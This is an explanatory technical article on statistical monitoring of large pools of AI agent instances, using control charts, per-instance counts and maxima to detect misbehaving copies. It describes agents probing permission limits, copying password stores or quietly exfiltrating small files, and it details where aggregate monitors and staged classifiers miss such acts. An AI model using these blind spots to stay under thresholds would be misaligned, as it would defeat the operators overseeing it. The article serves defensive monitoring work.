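# Monitoring large pools of short-lived AI instances: aggregate metrics and the detection of individual misbehaviour

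## AI instances, pools and the metrics that summarise them

Companies now run thousands of AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling software tools. A copy may run for only a few minutes before it finishes its task and another replaces it. Nobody can follow every copy's work, so operators mostly watch totals, rates and percentiles for the whole group and open a single copy's record only when something draws attention to it. Whether one misbehaving copy shows up in these figures depends on which statistics the operator chooses, what the operator stores, and how quickly copies are replaced.

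### A pool of coding agents

A software company might use agents to repair failing tests. When a test fails, a scheduler starts a fresh copy of the agent and gives it the test, the relevant code, and tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The copy works for a few minutes, submits a change and shuts down. An *instance* is one such copy, from start to shutdown, with its own task and its own context (the text available to the model). A *pool* is the set of instances that the company runs and monitors together. *Churn* is the continual ending of instances and starting of new ones.

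A permission system checks every tool call and denies some of them, such as an attempt to write outside the project folder. The company can keep the outcome in a *per-instance record*, which is data filed under one instance's identity. This record may be only a count of denied calls, or it may be a full *transcript*, the stored sequence of the instance's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs. Alternatively, the company can add the outcome to an *aggregate metric*, a number computed over many instances, such as denied calls per hour across the pool. Anyone who holds the records can compute the metric from them, but nobody can reconstruct the records from the metric.

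Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can supply both kinds of data. Its documentation describes a counter that records each new session, and optional traces that link a user's prompt to the model requests and tool runs that followed. When an agent starts a subagent, the subagent's activity appears within the parent's trace. Each entry includes a session identifier unless an administrator turns that identifier off.

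A turn in Claude Code, the stretch of work between two user messages, is usually short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of millions of interactions, put the 99.9th percentile of turn length at about 42 minutes and the median far below that, according to a passage quoted on the personal site Ftrain. A session can last longer because it may include several turns.

Anthropic also gave the best public figure for the size of a pool, in a blog post of 17 September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An online monitor screened every action before it ran and, of more than a billion decisions that month, blocked about one in 47,000. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reports this block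 rate.

That blocking rate is an aggregate metric, so it doesn't show how the blocked decisions were spread across instances. One in 47,000 of a billion decisions is roughly 21,000 blocked decisions. They could have come from 21,000 instances that were each blocked once, or from a hundred instances that were each blocked about two hundred times. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that individual agents rarely misbehave. Anthropic may well be right, but the published rate is a share of decisions and can't be used to work out how many agents misbehaved.

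As a smaller, hypothetical example, suppose the software company starts 10,000 instances an hour, each makes 20 tool calls, and the permission system normally denies 1% of calls. The pool then makes 200,000 calls an hour, about 2,000 of which are denied. The average instance collects 0.2 denials, and about 82% of instances collect none. If each instance lives for six minutes, around 1,000 are running at any moment and the pool turns over ten times an hour. For simplicity, the example gives every instance the same 1% denial rate and leaves out any effect of one denial on the chance of another. Neither simplification holds exactly in practice, since an instance that lacks access to a folder it needs may try that folder several times.

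### Why operators aggregate

The most obvious reason to summarise a pool with metrics is the volume of data. In an ordinary web service, a trace mainly records which component called which, with fairly predictable parameters. In an agent system, a model writes the inputs and outputs, so a useful trace must also hold the text of each step, as *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out. The survey lists the quantity of data as an open problem for the field, and one that grows if operators also save the model's internal values or snapshots of an agent's state.

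In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) consider a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. They argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractical, and that the data sit with several parties who do not share them. Anthropic found that screening for policy violations with smaller models, called real-time classifiers, could add more than 20% to the cost of running the main model. People must then review what the classifiers flag. Srikumar and Nguyen point to security operations centres, the teams that watch corporate networks for intrusions, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% report burnout. They advise logging selectively and concentrating monitoring on high-stakes deployments. Network engineers made a similar concession when they began recording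 only a sample of data packets, such as one in a thousand.

Storage is another constraint, because metrics software keeps a separate series for every distinct combination of label values attached to a metric. Engineers call the number of combinations the metric's cardinality. OpenTelemetry, the open standard through which Claude Code exports its data, gives the example of a web shop that counts requests by page (home or cart) and by outcome (success or failure), which makes four series. Adding a label with 10,000 possible values can turn those four series into 40,000. Prometheus' *Metric and label naming*, a guide for users of a widely deployed open-source metrics system, therefore warns against labels that have no upper bound, such as user IDs. Grafana Labs' *Use bounded labels*, from a vendor of monitoring software, also rules out session IDs, because every new value creates another series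 that the customer pays for.

An instance identifier is this sort of label, and churn makes the problem worse. The example pool would create 240,000 new series a day for a single metric. OpenTelemetry's software by default tracks at most 2,000 label combinations per metric, so one shared counter that kept cumulative totals for the pool would reach the limit in twelve minutes. OpenTelemetry explains that the software then keeps counting but puts every further combination into a single overflow entry. The pool's total stays correct, but the metric no longer identifies later instances. An operator who wants to know which instance made a call must therefore look in logs or traces, whose cost grows with the amount of activity. Claude Code has settings that strip labels from its metrics, which Anthropic's documentation says makes storage cheaper and the data less detailed.

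Privacy is another reason to use group figures. Transcripts of coding or banking work contain source code, customer details and sometimes passwords. Claude Code's traces omit prompt text and tool-call content by default, and Anthropic used what it calls a privacy-preserving tool for its study of agent autonomy. Many regulated firms bought AI services under zero data retention, under which the provider analyses prompts and responses and then discards them.

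Keeping logs helps detect misuse but reduces privacy. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable tier of models, starting with Claude Fable 5, and kept data for 30 days instead. The company argued that the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many tasks, sessions and accounts, so a system that scans each interaction and then deletes it cannot detect the pattern. For example, requests made with a stolen credential look ordinary one at a time. Anthropic did not argue that detection required 30 days specifically. After banks and other customers objected, it designed a version in which the logs stay in the customer's own cloud storage and automated systems analyse them there. The alerts contain neither prompts nor responses, according to Help Net Security's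 *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

### What counts as an individual

All instances of one model run on the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any given input. This makes a pool of instances unlike a workforce or a rack of disks, where each member is physically different. Two instances of one model differ in their context, task, available tools, any state stored from earlier work, and the server they run on. Their outputs also vary by chance, because a language model normally draws each next word from a range of likely candidates. Even identical instances with identical inputs can produce different text after a few sentences.

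"Individual misbehaviour" in a pool therefore usually means a bad run. Wang and colleagues cite a method for finding the step that went wrong in such a run. A run is a sequence of states and actions, σ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₜ, sₜ), and f(σ) equals 1 if the run completes its task and 0 if it fails. The run g(σ, i) is the same run with action aᵢ replaced by a normal one. If f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1, then action i was the anomalous step. Wang and colleagues consider this too narrow, partly because a run can finish successfully and still contain an error. The same objection applies to misconduct, since a coding agent that repairs its test using files it should not have read has f(σ) = 1 and counts as a success in any metric built on completed tasks.

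A bad run may have a local cause, such as a web page with hostile instructions that only one instance opened. The cause may also lie in the shared weights, in which case every other copy would be liable to do the same in the same situation. If the model commits a serious breach in one run out of 100,000, the example pool will produce a breach every ten hours on average, each time from a different instance. Shutting down the instance responsible achieves little, because it would have ended within minutes anyway. An operator who has stored the instance's state can restart copies from that point and count how many repeat the act, which helps to distinguish a freak event from a tendency. Wang and colleagues note that agent systems are better suited to this kind of reproduction than conventional software services.

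Misbehaviour sometimes spans several instances. Help Net Security describes an operation, documented in Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026, that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Each instance's record may look unremarkable, so investigators have to link the records through something the instances share, in this case the credentials.

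### Three patterns of misbehaviour

Misbehaviour can enter a pool's data in quite different ways, and the example pool allows a comparison of their size.

In an *extreme act*, one instance does a single thing that no legitimate task calls for, such as trying to copy the company's password store. If the permission system denies the call, the hourly total of denials rises from 2,000 to 2,001, a change too small to serve as a warning. A monitor that reads each action can catch the call from its content alone.

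A *persistent deviation* is milder and lasts for the instance's whole life. For example, an instance that probes the limits of its permissions might have 10% of its calls denied, ten times the normal rate. Over 20 calls, that is two expected denials, compared with 0.2 for an ordinary instance. No single call stands out, and the pool's expected total rises by fewer than two denials. Only the instance's own count provides evidence of the deviation, and that evidence stays limited because the instance ends after 20 calls.

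A *pool-wide shift* is a small change across all instances. After a model update, for example, the denial rate might rise from 1% to 1.1%. The average number of denials per instance then rises from 0.2 to 0.22, and a reviewer could read hundreds of transcripts without noticing, but the pool's total rises by 200 an hour. Only an aggregate metric is likely to reveal such a shift, which is the best argument for keeping these metrics even where full transcripts are available.

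### False alarms, missed detections and base rates

A monitor raises a false alarm when it flags a normal instance, and misses a detection when it fails to flag a misbehaving one. Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The table shows the results of a simple rule that flags any instance in the example pool with at least a given number of denied calls. It covers a hypothetical case in which one instance an hour shows the persistent deviation described above, with 10% of its calls denied.

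| Denied calls needed for a flag | Normal instances flagged per hour | Chance of flagging the deviating instance | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 169 | 61% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 10 | 32% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 13% | 24% |

None of these settings works well. At a threshold of three, the rule misses two out of three deviating instances, and about 97% of its flags are on instances that did nothing unusual. It would produce about 1,700 flags a week, which would take about 20 hours a day to read at five minutes per flag. There would probably be even more false alarms in practice, because real denials cluster in particular tasks.

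The poor hit rate comes mostly from the *base rate*, the share of instances that are misbehaving. If one instance in 10,000 is deviating, a rule that wrongly flags one normal instance in a thousand produces about ten false alarms for each real case. If 100 instances an hour were deviating, about three in four alarms from the same threshold of three would be correct. Judging how far to trust a detector's alarms therefore requires both its error rates and an estimate of how common the misbehaviour is, which is usually a guess for rare misconduct by AI agents.

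The same arithmetic applies to more capable detectors. Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation for harm straight after it responds. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that, for Claude Fable 5, this method found 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the method was measured against another classifier, these figures leave out harmful conversations that both missed. If a detector with the 94% and 1% rates screened the example pool while one instance an hour was doing serious harm, it would nearly always flag that instance, along with about 100 harmless ones.

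Operators respond by checking in stages. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computation its classifiers require from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavy one only on what the light check flags. The company rations human attention in a similar way on its internal platform. Mint reports that a second monitor, which examines activity after the fact, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of those reach a person. Staging makes the false alarms manageable, but no later stage examines an instance that the first, lightest check has passed as normal.

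## Control charts for a whole pool

The number of denied calls in a pool varies from hour to hour even when nothing is wrong, so an operator needs a rule for deciding which changes to investigate. Factories faced the same problem a century ago and adopted the *control chart*, a plot of a metric over time with limits that ordinary variation rarely crosses.

### Common causes and special causes

Walter Shewhart devised the control chart at Bell Labs in the 1920s. He distinguished variation that is always present in a process from variation that something new introduces. *Common-cause variation* is the combined effect of many small influences. In the example pool, these include which tests happen to fail, which files they touch, and randomness in the model's choice of words. *Special-cause variation* has a particular source, such as a model update or a faulty permission setting.

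An operator can look for a special cause and remove it. Common-cause variation has no specific cause to find in any one hour, and only a change to the process itself, such as clearer instructions for every instance, will reduce it. W. Edwards Deming, who popularised Shewhart's methods, warned against adjusting a process in response to ordinary variation, which he called *tampering*, because the adjustments make the results more erratic. An operator who rolled back the model whenever denials rose above their average of 2,000 would do so in about half of all hours.

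A point outside the limits is a reason to look for a special cause. The chart can't identify that cause or show whether it is harmful.

### The proportion chart

For yes-or-no outcomes such as allowed and denied calls, the standard tool is the proportion chart, or p-chart. In each period i, the operator divides the number of denied calls xᵢ by the number of calls nᵢ and plots the result, pᵢ = xᵢ/nᵢ. The centre line p̄ is the average proportion over a reference period when the process seemed stable. The control limits are

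p̄ ± 3√(p̄(1 − p̄)/nᵢ).

The square root is the standard deviation of a proportion under the binomial model, which assumes that every call has the same chance of denial and that calls don't affect one another. The multiplier of three is a convention and is the default in the software guide *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)*.

The example pool makes 200,000 calls an hour with a 1% denial rate, so the expected count is 2,000 denials an hour. The count's standard deviation is √(200,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 44.5, which puts the limits at about 1,867 and 2,133. The lower limit is also useful because a sudden fall in denials may mean the permission system has stopped checking some calls.

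If a model update raises the denial rate to 1.1%, the expected count rises to 2,200, which is above the upper limit. Some hours will still fall below the limit by chance, but the first hour after the update has about a 92% chance of raising an alarm.

The usual measure of a chart's performance is its *average run length*, the mean number of observations before it raises an alarm, true or false. When nothing has changed, a normally distributed count falls outside three-sigma limits (three standard deviations either side of the mean) 0.27% of the time, so the average run length is 1/0.0027, or about 370 observations. An hourly chart would therefore raise a false alarm about every 15 days. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a factory that takes 30 samples an hour and so reaches 370 in 12.3 hours. An operator who plotted denials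 every minute would get a false alarm about every six hours.

The proportion chart is slow to detect small changes because it tests each hour separately. A shift of one standard deviation adds 44.5 denials an hour and raises the denial rate from 1% to about 1.022%. Each hour then has about a 2.3% chance of crossing the upper limit, so the alarm takes 44 hours on average. Most of the hourly counts in that time would lie above the centre line, but the three-sigma rule is based only on whether a single count crosses a limit.

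### Moving averages and cumulative sums

Later charts detect small shifts sooner by combining evidence from successive periods. Roberts introduced the *exponentially weighted moving average*, or EWMA, in 1959. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* notes that its original name was the geometric moving average. After each observation xᵢ, the operator updates an average zᵢ:

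zᵢ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)zᵢ₋₁.

The average starts at the normal mean μ. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the newest observation, and the weight of each older one shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ at every step. With σ as the standard deviation of a single observation, the limits are

μ ± Lσ√((λ/(2 − λ))(1 − (1 − λ)²ⁱ)).

A common choice is λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938. For the example pool, the limits then settle at about 2,000 ± 44 denials, much closer to the centre than those of the proportion chart, because averaging removes much of the hourly noise. A sustained rise of 44.5 denials an hour raises the average to about the limit, and ordinary variation soon pushes it over. But a single bad hour is less likely to raise an alarm. If the average stands at 2,000, it takes more than 2,200 denials in one hour, compared with 2,134 on the proportion chart.

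The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which Page published in 1954, adds up departures from the mean. The operator first converts each count to standard deviations, yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/σ, and then updates two running sums that start at zero:

Cᵢ⁺ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁⁺ + yᵢ − k)

Cᵢ⁻ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁⁻ − yᵢ − k).

The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k keeps ordinary variation from building up. With k = 0.5 and no shift, the upper sum tends to fall by half a unit an hour and keeps returning to zero. After an upward shift of one standard deviation, it rises by an average of half a unit an hour and takes about ten hours to pass h = 5.

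The best k is half the size of the shift that the operator most wants to detect. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that this choice gives the shortest average delay for that shift among all charts with the same false-alarm run length. The chart detects shifts of other sizes more slowly than a chart designed for them would, so the operator has to decide in advance which size matters most.

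*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares the methods on 15 simulated measurements with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. After the seventh measurement, the mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations. No point crosses the ordinary three-sigma limits. The EWMA raises an alarm at the tenth measurement and the CUSUM at the twelfth. One short series isn't enough to rank the methods, so the chapter also calculates their average run lengths. The table below applies these to the example pool and gives the average number of hours before an alarm.

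| Shift in standard deviations | Denial rate after the shift | Three-sigma chart | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | CUSUM, k = 0.5 and h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 1.000% | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 1.011% | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 | 1.022% | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.044% | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 1.067% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

With these settings, the CUSUM and EWMA produce fewer false alarms than the three-sigma chart and detect a one-sigma shift about four times as fast. The three-sigma chart is faster for shifts of about three standard deviations or more. The rise to 1.1% in the example pool is a shift of 4.5 standard deviations, so the three-sigma chart usually catches it in the first hour, while the CUSUM typically takes two hours. Many industrial operators run both charts. Another option is an EWMA with λ = 0.4, which has the same false-alarm run length as the three-sigma chart but takes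 only 13 observations to detect a one-sigma shift.

After an alarm, the CUSUM also gives a rough estimate of the new mean, μ + σk + σC⁺/N, where N is the number of consecutive periods in which the sum has stayed above zero. In the simulated series the estimate was 55.2, and the true mean was about 56.5. The start of that run of periods suggests when the change began, and an operator can compare that time with a log of recent updates.

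An operator who has just fixed a problem may want a more sensitive chart for a while, in case the fix did not work. Lucas and Crosier proposed in 1982 starting the sums at h/2 instead of zero in this situation. This *head start* cuts the average delay for a one-sigma shift from 10.4 observations to 6.4, but shortens the false-alarm run length only from 465 to 430.

None of these charts would reveal the instance in the example pool that persistently deviates, because it moves the hourly total by only about 0.04 standard deviations.

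### Why textbook limits fail on very large pools

The run lengths in the table assume that the operator knows the normal mean and standard deviation and that successive observations are independent. The binomial formula also assumes a constant underlying denial rate. Real pools violate all of these assumptions, and the consequences are worse for a large pool than for a small one.

*Overdispersion* is more variation between instances or periods than the assumed probability model predicts. Suppose the example pool's true denial rate varies from hour to hour with the work it receives, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points around its 1% average. This variation alone gives the hourly count a standard deviation of about 200 denials, far more than the binomial standard deviation of 44.5. The combined standard deviation is about 205, so the limits at 1,867 and 2,133 are only two-thirds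 of a standard deviation from the centre. About half of all hours would fall outside them even if nothing were wrong.

The same variation in the rate would have little effect on a pool one-hundredth the size. With 2,000 calls an hour, the binomial standard deviation is 4.5 denials and the varying rate adds only a little to it, so about 0.6% of hours would raise a false alarm. More calls reduce the random error in a measured proportion but don't make the workload steadier, so past a certain pool size the binomial limits reflect a source of variation that is almost irrelevant.

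Laney (2006), in *Improved Control Charts for Attributes*, blames this problem for the many false alarms that proportion charts produce. His repair, the p-prime chart, estimates the extra variation from the data. The operator first expresses each period's proportion as a distance from the centre line in binomial standard deviations:

zᵢ = (pᵢ − p̄)/σₚᵢ, where σₚᵢ = √(p̄(1 − p̄)/nᵢ).

The next step is to take the absolute differences between successive values of z and divide their mean by 1.128, a constant that converts the average gap between two normal observations into a standard deviation. The result, σ_z, multiplies the width of the old limits:

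p̄ ± 3σₚᵢσ_z.

If the data are binomial, σ_z is about 1 and the limits hardly change. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* advises operators to suspect overdispersion when the limits on an ordinary chart look unnaturally tight. The software it describes screens out extreme differences before it computes σ_z, so one bad period doesn't widen the limits for all the others.

In the overdispersed pool, σ_z would be about 4.6 if each hour's variation is independent of the next. The upper limit rises from 2,133 to about 2,615 denials. This removes most false alarms, but a rise in the average rate from 1% to 1.1% is now only about one standard deviation. The p-prime chart would take about two days on average to detect it, and a CUSUM with the same corrected standard deviation would take about 11 hours. The 92% chance of an alarm in the first hour therefore applies only to a pool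 with a very steady workload. Operators of less steady pools can recover some of the lost sensitivity by identifying and accounting for the causes of the variation.

Correlation between successive periods causes a different error. A large batch of unusual tasks or an expired credential can raise denials for several hours in a row. Neighbouring hours then resemble one another, so the differences between them understate how much the denial rate varies over a day. If the correlation between one hour and the next is 0.75, Laney's method estimates a standard deviation only half as large as the true one. Limits meant to be at three standard deviations are then at 1.5, and about 13% of ordinary hours cross them. The factory in *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach* had correlated temperature readings, and classical charts would have stopped production far more often than its existing rules did. CUSUM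 and EWMA charts are also prone to false alarms, because a run of related high values looks much like a lasting shift.

One remedy is to model the correlation and chart the model's prediction errors. Another is to set the threshold by running the chart over several weeks of past data and counting the alarms. The second method is simpler and makes fewer assumptions, but it requires a long record from a period without serious problems.

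### When the baseline moves

Even a well-estimated baseline goes out of date. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists changes that can alter a deployed system's behaviour, including new kinds of prompts, different users and updates to models or tools. Xie argues that operators may then have to suspend their old statistical guarantees and establish new ones.

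Some of these changes happen without notice, especially when the operator rents a model from another company. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 model endpoints (the network addresses through which customers use a model) from ten providers over more than four months. The checks measured the probabilities each model gave to possible next words and found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints. The researchers had no independent record of updates to compare these with. When they asked some providers about earlier cases, two declined to give details, though one of the two, Nebius AI, said it made changes regularly.

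A fixed set of test prompts helps separate a change in the model from a change in the work. Because the prompts stay the same, a lasting difference in the responses must come from the model or the software around it. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes such a monitor. The prompts may miss a change that affects only situations they don't cover.

After a known update, the operator can start a new chart with a new reference period. But if the new model misbehaves from its first hour, that misbehaviour will be built into the centre line. It is safer to run the old and new versions side by side on similar tasks and compare them before retiring the old baseline.

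Some systems change too continuously for control limits set from a fixed early period. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five language-model agents that answered questions and learned from one another. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time. The researchers compared the agents' responses, summarised the group's state as one number per time step, and plotted it with Shewhart limits. When the limits came from an early stretch of 200 steps, the agents' ordinary learning set off repeated alarms. Limits from the most recent 200 steps moved with the group and avoided most of these alarms.

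A moving baseline can also adjust to a harmful change if it is gradual enough. Helm and colleagues conjecture that any monitor faces this trade-off, although their evidence comes from simulations and a proof for one family of charts. An operator can at least keep a chart with a fixed baseline alongside the moving one, review it less often, and look for the cause of any long drift from the original baseline.

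### Which instances belong on one chart

Shewhart handled varied data with *rational subgrouping*. He grouped observations that should differ only through common causes, so that special causes would show up as differences between groups or over time. For a pool of agents, this usually means a separate chart for each type of task, model version or permission level.

A change in the mix of tasks can produce a convincing false alarm on a chart that combines them. Suppose 80% of the example pool's calls come from test repairs, with a denial rate of 0.5%, and 20% come from software upgrades, with a rate of 3%. The overall rate is 1%. If upgrades grow to 24% of calls, the overall rate rises to 1.1%, the same rise that the model update caused earlier. The denial rate for each type of task has not changed, so separate charts would show two steady lines.

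Pooling can also hide a real change in one type of task. For example, one task type might account for 5% of calls, or 10,000 an hour, and normally have a 1% denial rate. If its rate rises to 1.5%, it produces 50 extra denials an hour. On the pool's binomial chart, this is a shift of 1.1 standard deviations, which takes more than a day to detect on average. On a chart for that task type alone, the same increase is a shift of five standard deviations and has about a 95% chance of raising an alarm in the first hour.

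Using more charts produces more false alarms. Twenty independent hourly charts with three-sigma limits would together produce one about every 18 hours, compared with every 15 days for a single chart. Widening the limits to about 3.8 standard deviations brings the combined rate back to that of a single chart. The chart for the 5% task type would still have a better than 80% chance of detecting the rise within an hour, so dividing the pool is worthwhile in this case. It is no longer worthwhile when the groups are so small that a meaningful change can't be distinguished from random variation.

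The correction for multiple charts depends on setting each threshold accurately, which takes a lot of data. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) describes ten CUSUM tests for degradation in language models, two for each of five signals. The researchers aimed to guarantee a limit on false alarms across all ten, but alarms on healthy data showed that they had not achieved it. In a separate simulation with 12 independent signals, they chose thresholds that gave no false alarms on two calibration series. On new data with no real change, at least one signal raised an alarm 98.5% of the time.

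### A test that allows constant checking

Control charts are designed to raise false alarms at a chosen average rate. If the average run length is 370, meaning one false alarm every 370 observations on average, the chance of at least one in the first 370 is about 63%, and it approaches certainty as monitoring continues. *Always-valid* sequential tests instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator looks at the results.

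*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applied such tests to monitoring language-model products. In Li's system, a cheap model scores every response and a stronger model, the judge, scores a sample. If the scores fall, the product may have become worse or the judge may have changed. To tell which, Li had the judge repeatedly re-score a fixed set of items that people had already rated. A change in the product can't affect these items, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings must come from the judge.

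The test for a changed judge keeps a running value W that starts at 1. In the version that looks for a fall, each new observation multiplies W by

eᵢ = 1 + λᵢ(q₀ − gᵢ).

Here gᵢ is the gap on a scale from 0 to 1, q₀ is its normal mean, and λᵢ is a weight that depends only on earlier observations. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the EWMA.) If nothing has changed, the factor averages 1 and W does not tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance of W ever reaching 1/α is then at most α, so a threshold of 20 limits the lifetime chance of a false alarm to 5%. Li raised the threshold further because the system ran several tests at once.

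For comparison, Li ran what the paper describes as the usual industry method on the same data. That method, which applies an ordinary significance test to a rolling window every time a new observation arrives, raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. When Li replaced the judge with a different model version, the always-valid system correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. In a harder case, where Li gave the judge stricter scoring instructions that also disturbed the main quality monitor, the system attributed the change correctly in 110 of 120 runs.

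Li's results also support rational subgrouping. In a partly synthetic test, quality fell slightly in only one topic, and the cheap model could not detect the fall. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected it, whether the judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of responses. Separate tests for each topic detected it at the same sampling rates, although not in every run.

Even when the judge scored every response, the median detection delay in the partly synthetic tests was 327 responses. A pool that produces 10,000 results an hour would reach that number in about two minutes, but a rare type of task might take days. The guarantee covers only changes relative to the chosen baseline, so a shift in the mix of work can raise a statistically correct alarm that has nothing to do with misconduct. Li measured the quality of responses and did not test how well the same method would detect agents that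 exceed their permissions.

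## How averaging hides one instance, and which statistics keep it visible

Control charts for a whole pool miss a single bad instance because its effect on an aggregate metric shrinks as the pool grows, which is called *dilution*. Other statistics computed from the same data avoid most of this dilution.

### Dilution

Suppose the permission system denies all 20 calls of one instance in the example pool. An ordinary instance averages 0.2 denials, so this one adds 19.8 to the hour's total, or 0.45 of the total's standard deviation of 44.5. This raises the chance that the total crosses the upper control limit from about 0.1% to 0.5%. About seven such instances in the same hour would bring the expected total up to the limit, and the chart would still raise an alarm only about half the time.

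More generally, let n instances make k calls each, with a normal denial rate p, and let one of them have a rate q. It adds k(q − p) to the expected total, whose standard deviation is √(nkp(1 − p)). The shift in standard deviations is

d = (q − p)√(k/(np(1 − p))).

An instance's effect on the pool's average shrinks in proportion to n, while the random variation in the average shrinks with the square root of n. The shift, measured in standard deviations, therefore also shrinks with the square root of n. The instance with 20 denials reaches three standard deviations only if the pool starts about 220 instances an hour or fewer. These figures assume binomial variation. With the overdispersion described earlier, which raised the standard deviation to about 205, it would take 31 such instances to reach the limit instead of seven.

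A percentile line can hide a misbehaving instance too. In the example pool of 10,000 instances, the 99th percentile of denials per instance is 2, and by design it leaves out the 100 instances with the most denials. About ten ordinary instances an hour have three or more denials, so the permission system could deny every call from another 90 before the 99th percentile rose.

### Metrics without a ceiling

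Dilution is so severe here because an instance with 20 calls can't have more than 20 denials. Bytes sent has no such ceiling, so a single instance can noticeably change the average. Suppose ordinary instances send one megabyte on average, with a standard deviation of one megabyte. The pool then sends 10,000 megabytes an hour, with a standard deviation of 100. One instance that uploads 5,000 megabytes raises both the total and the average by half, which would be visible on any chart. An instance that sends out a two-kilobyte password file has no visible effect on the same chart, although it may do more damage.

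Metrics without a ceiling often have large legitimate values too, so operators may choose methods that limit the influence of any one observation. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, tested such a method on simulated data with frequent outliers. Each observation multiplied the evidence for a change by 1.5 if it was above the normal centre and by 0.5 if it was below, however far away it was. This prevents false alarms from isolated outliers, but one huge upload counts for no more than a slightly large one. Operators using such a method need a separate rule for extreme single values.

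### Keeping a count for each instance

Keeping a small record for each instance restores most of the information lost in the total. An ordinary instance's count of denials has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.445, so twenty denials from one instance are 44.5 standard deviations above the mean. The same denials move the pool's total by only 0.45 standard deviations. The ratio is 100, the square root of the number of instances.

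The next table extends the earlier threshold comparison to five and six denials, still assuming that every ordinary call has an independent 1% chance of denial.

| Denied calls needed for a flag | False alarms in the pool | Chance of flagging an instance with 10% of calls denied | With 30% denied | With 50% denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 an hour | 13% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 5 | one every three days | 4% | 76% | 99% |
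| 6 | one every four months | 1% | 58% | 98% |

A threshold of five or six detects nearly every instance that has half its calls denied, with almost no false alarms. It is of little use for detecting an instance with a 10% denial rate. The counts need little storage because only about 1,000 instances run at once, and the operator can discard each count when the instance ends unless the count has crossed the threshold.

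However, the false-alarm figures change sharply if denial rates vary between instances. Suppose 1% of instances have 10% of their calls denied only because they lack access to a folder they need, and the rest have a slightly lower denial rate than before, so the pool still averages 2,000 denials an hour. A threshold of six now produces about one false alarm an hour instead of one every four months, and a threshold of four produces about 14 an hour. Overdispersion distorts estimates of rare extremes far more than estimates of averages.

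As with control charts, it is safer to set the threshold from past records. A week of records from the example pool covers 1.68 million instances, which is enough to find a threshold that ordinary instances cross about once a day, but not one they cross once in four months.

An operator can also compute aggregate metrics from the individual counts without averaging them. The simplest is the *maximum*, the highest count of any instance in the hour. It is three or four in nearly 99% of normal hours and jumps to 20 when one instance has every call denied. A *threshold count* is the number of instances whose count is at or above some level. If 30 instances in an hour each have 10% of their calls denied, the pool's total rises by only 1.2 standard deviations, but the number of instances with at least three denials roughly doubles, from 10 to 20, a rise of three standard deviations.

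A *top-k list* contains the k instances with the highest counts, for example the top ten each hour. It fixes the amount of review work in advance, and an instance with 20 denials would be at the top. But it contains ten instances even in an hour when all of them are ordinary, so it can't work as an alarm.

### When the maximum beats the sum

Statisticians compare these methods by giving each instance a score that follows a standard normal distribution if the instance is ordinary. A bad instance's score follows the same distribution shifted upwards. The largest of n ordinary scores rarely goes far above √(2 ln n), which is 4.3 for 10,000 instances, so one bad instance starts to stand out as the maximum when its shift is about 4.3 standard deviations. The sum of the scores has a standard deviation of √n, or 100, so a three-sigma test on the sum requires a shift of 300. For a million instances,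 the required shift is about 5.3 for the maximum and 3,000 for the sum.

A threshold of 4.3 would give a false alarm about one hour in twelve. Raising it to 5.1 gives the maximum the same false-alarm rate as the upper limit of a three-sigma chart. For a pool of 10,000, the table shows how large the shift must then be for each method to have an even chance of raising an alarm.

| Bad instances | Shift needed by the sum | Shift needed by the maximum |
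|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 30 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

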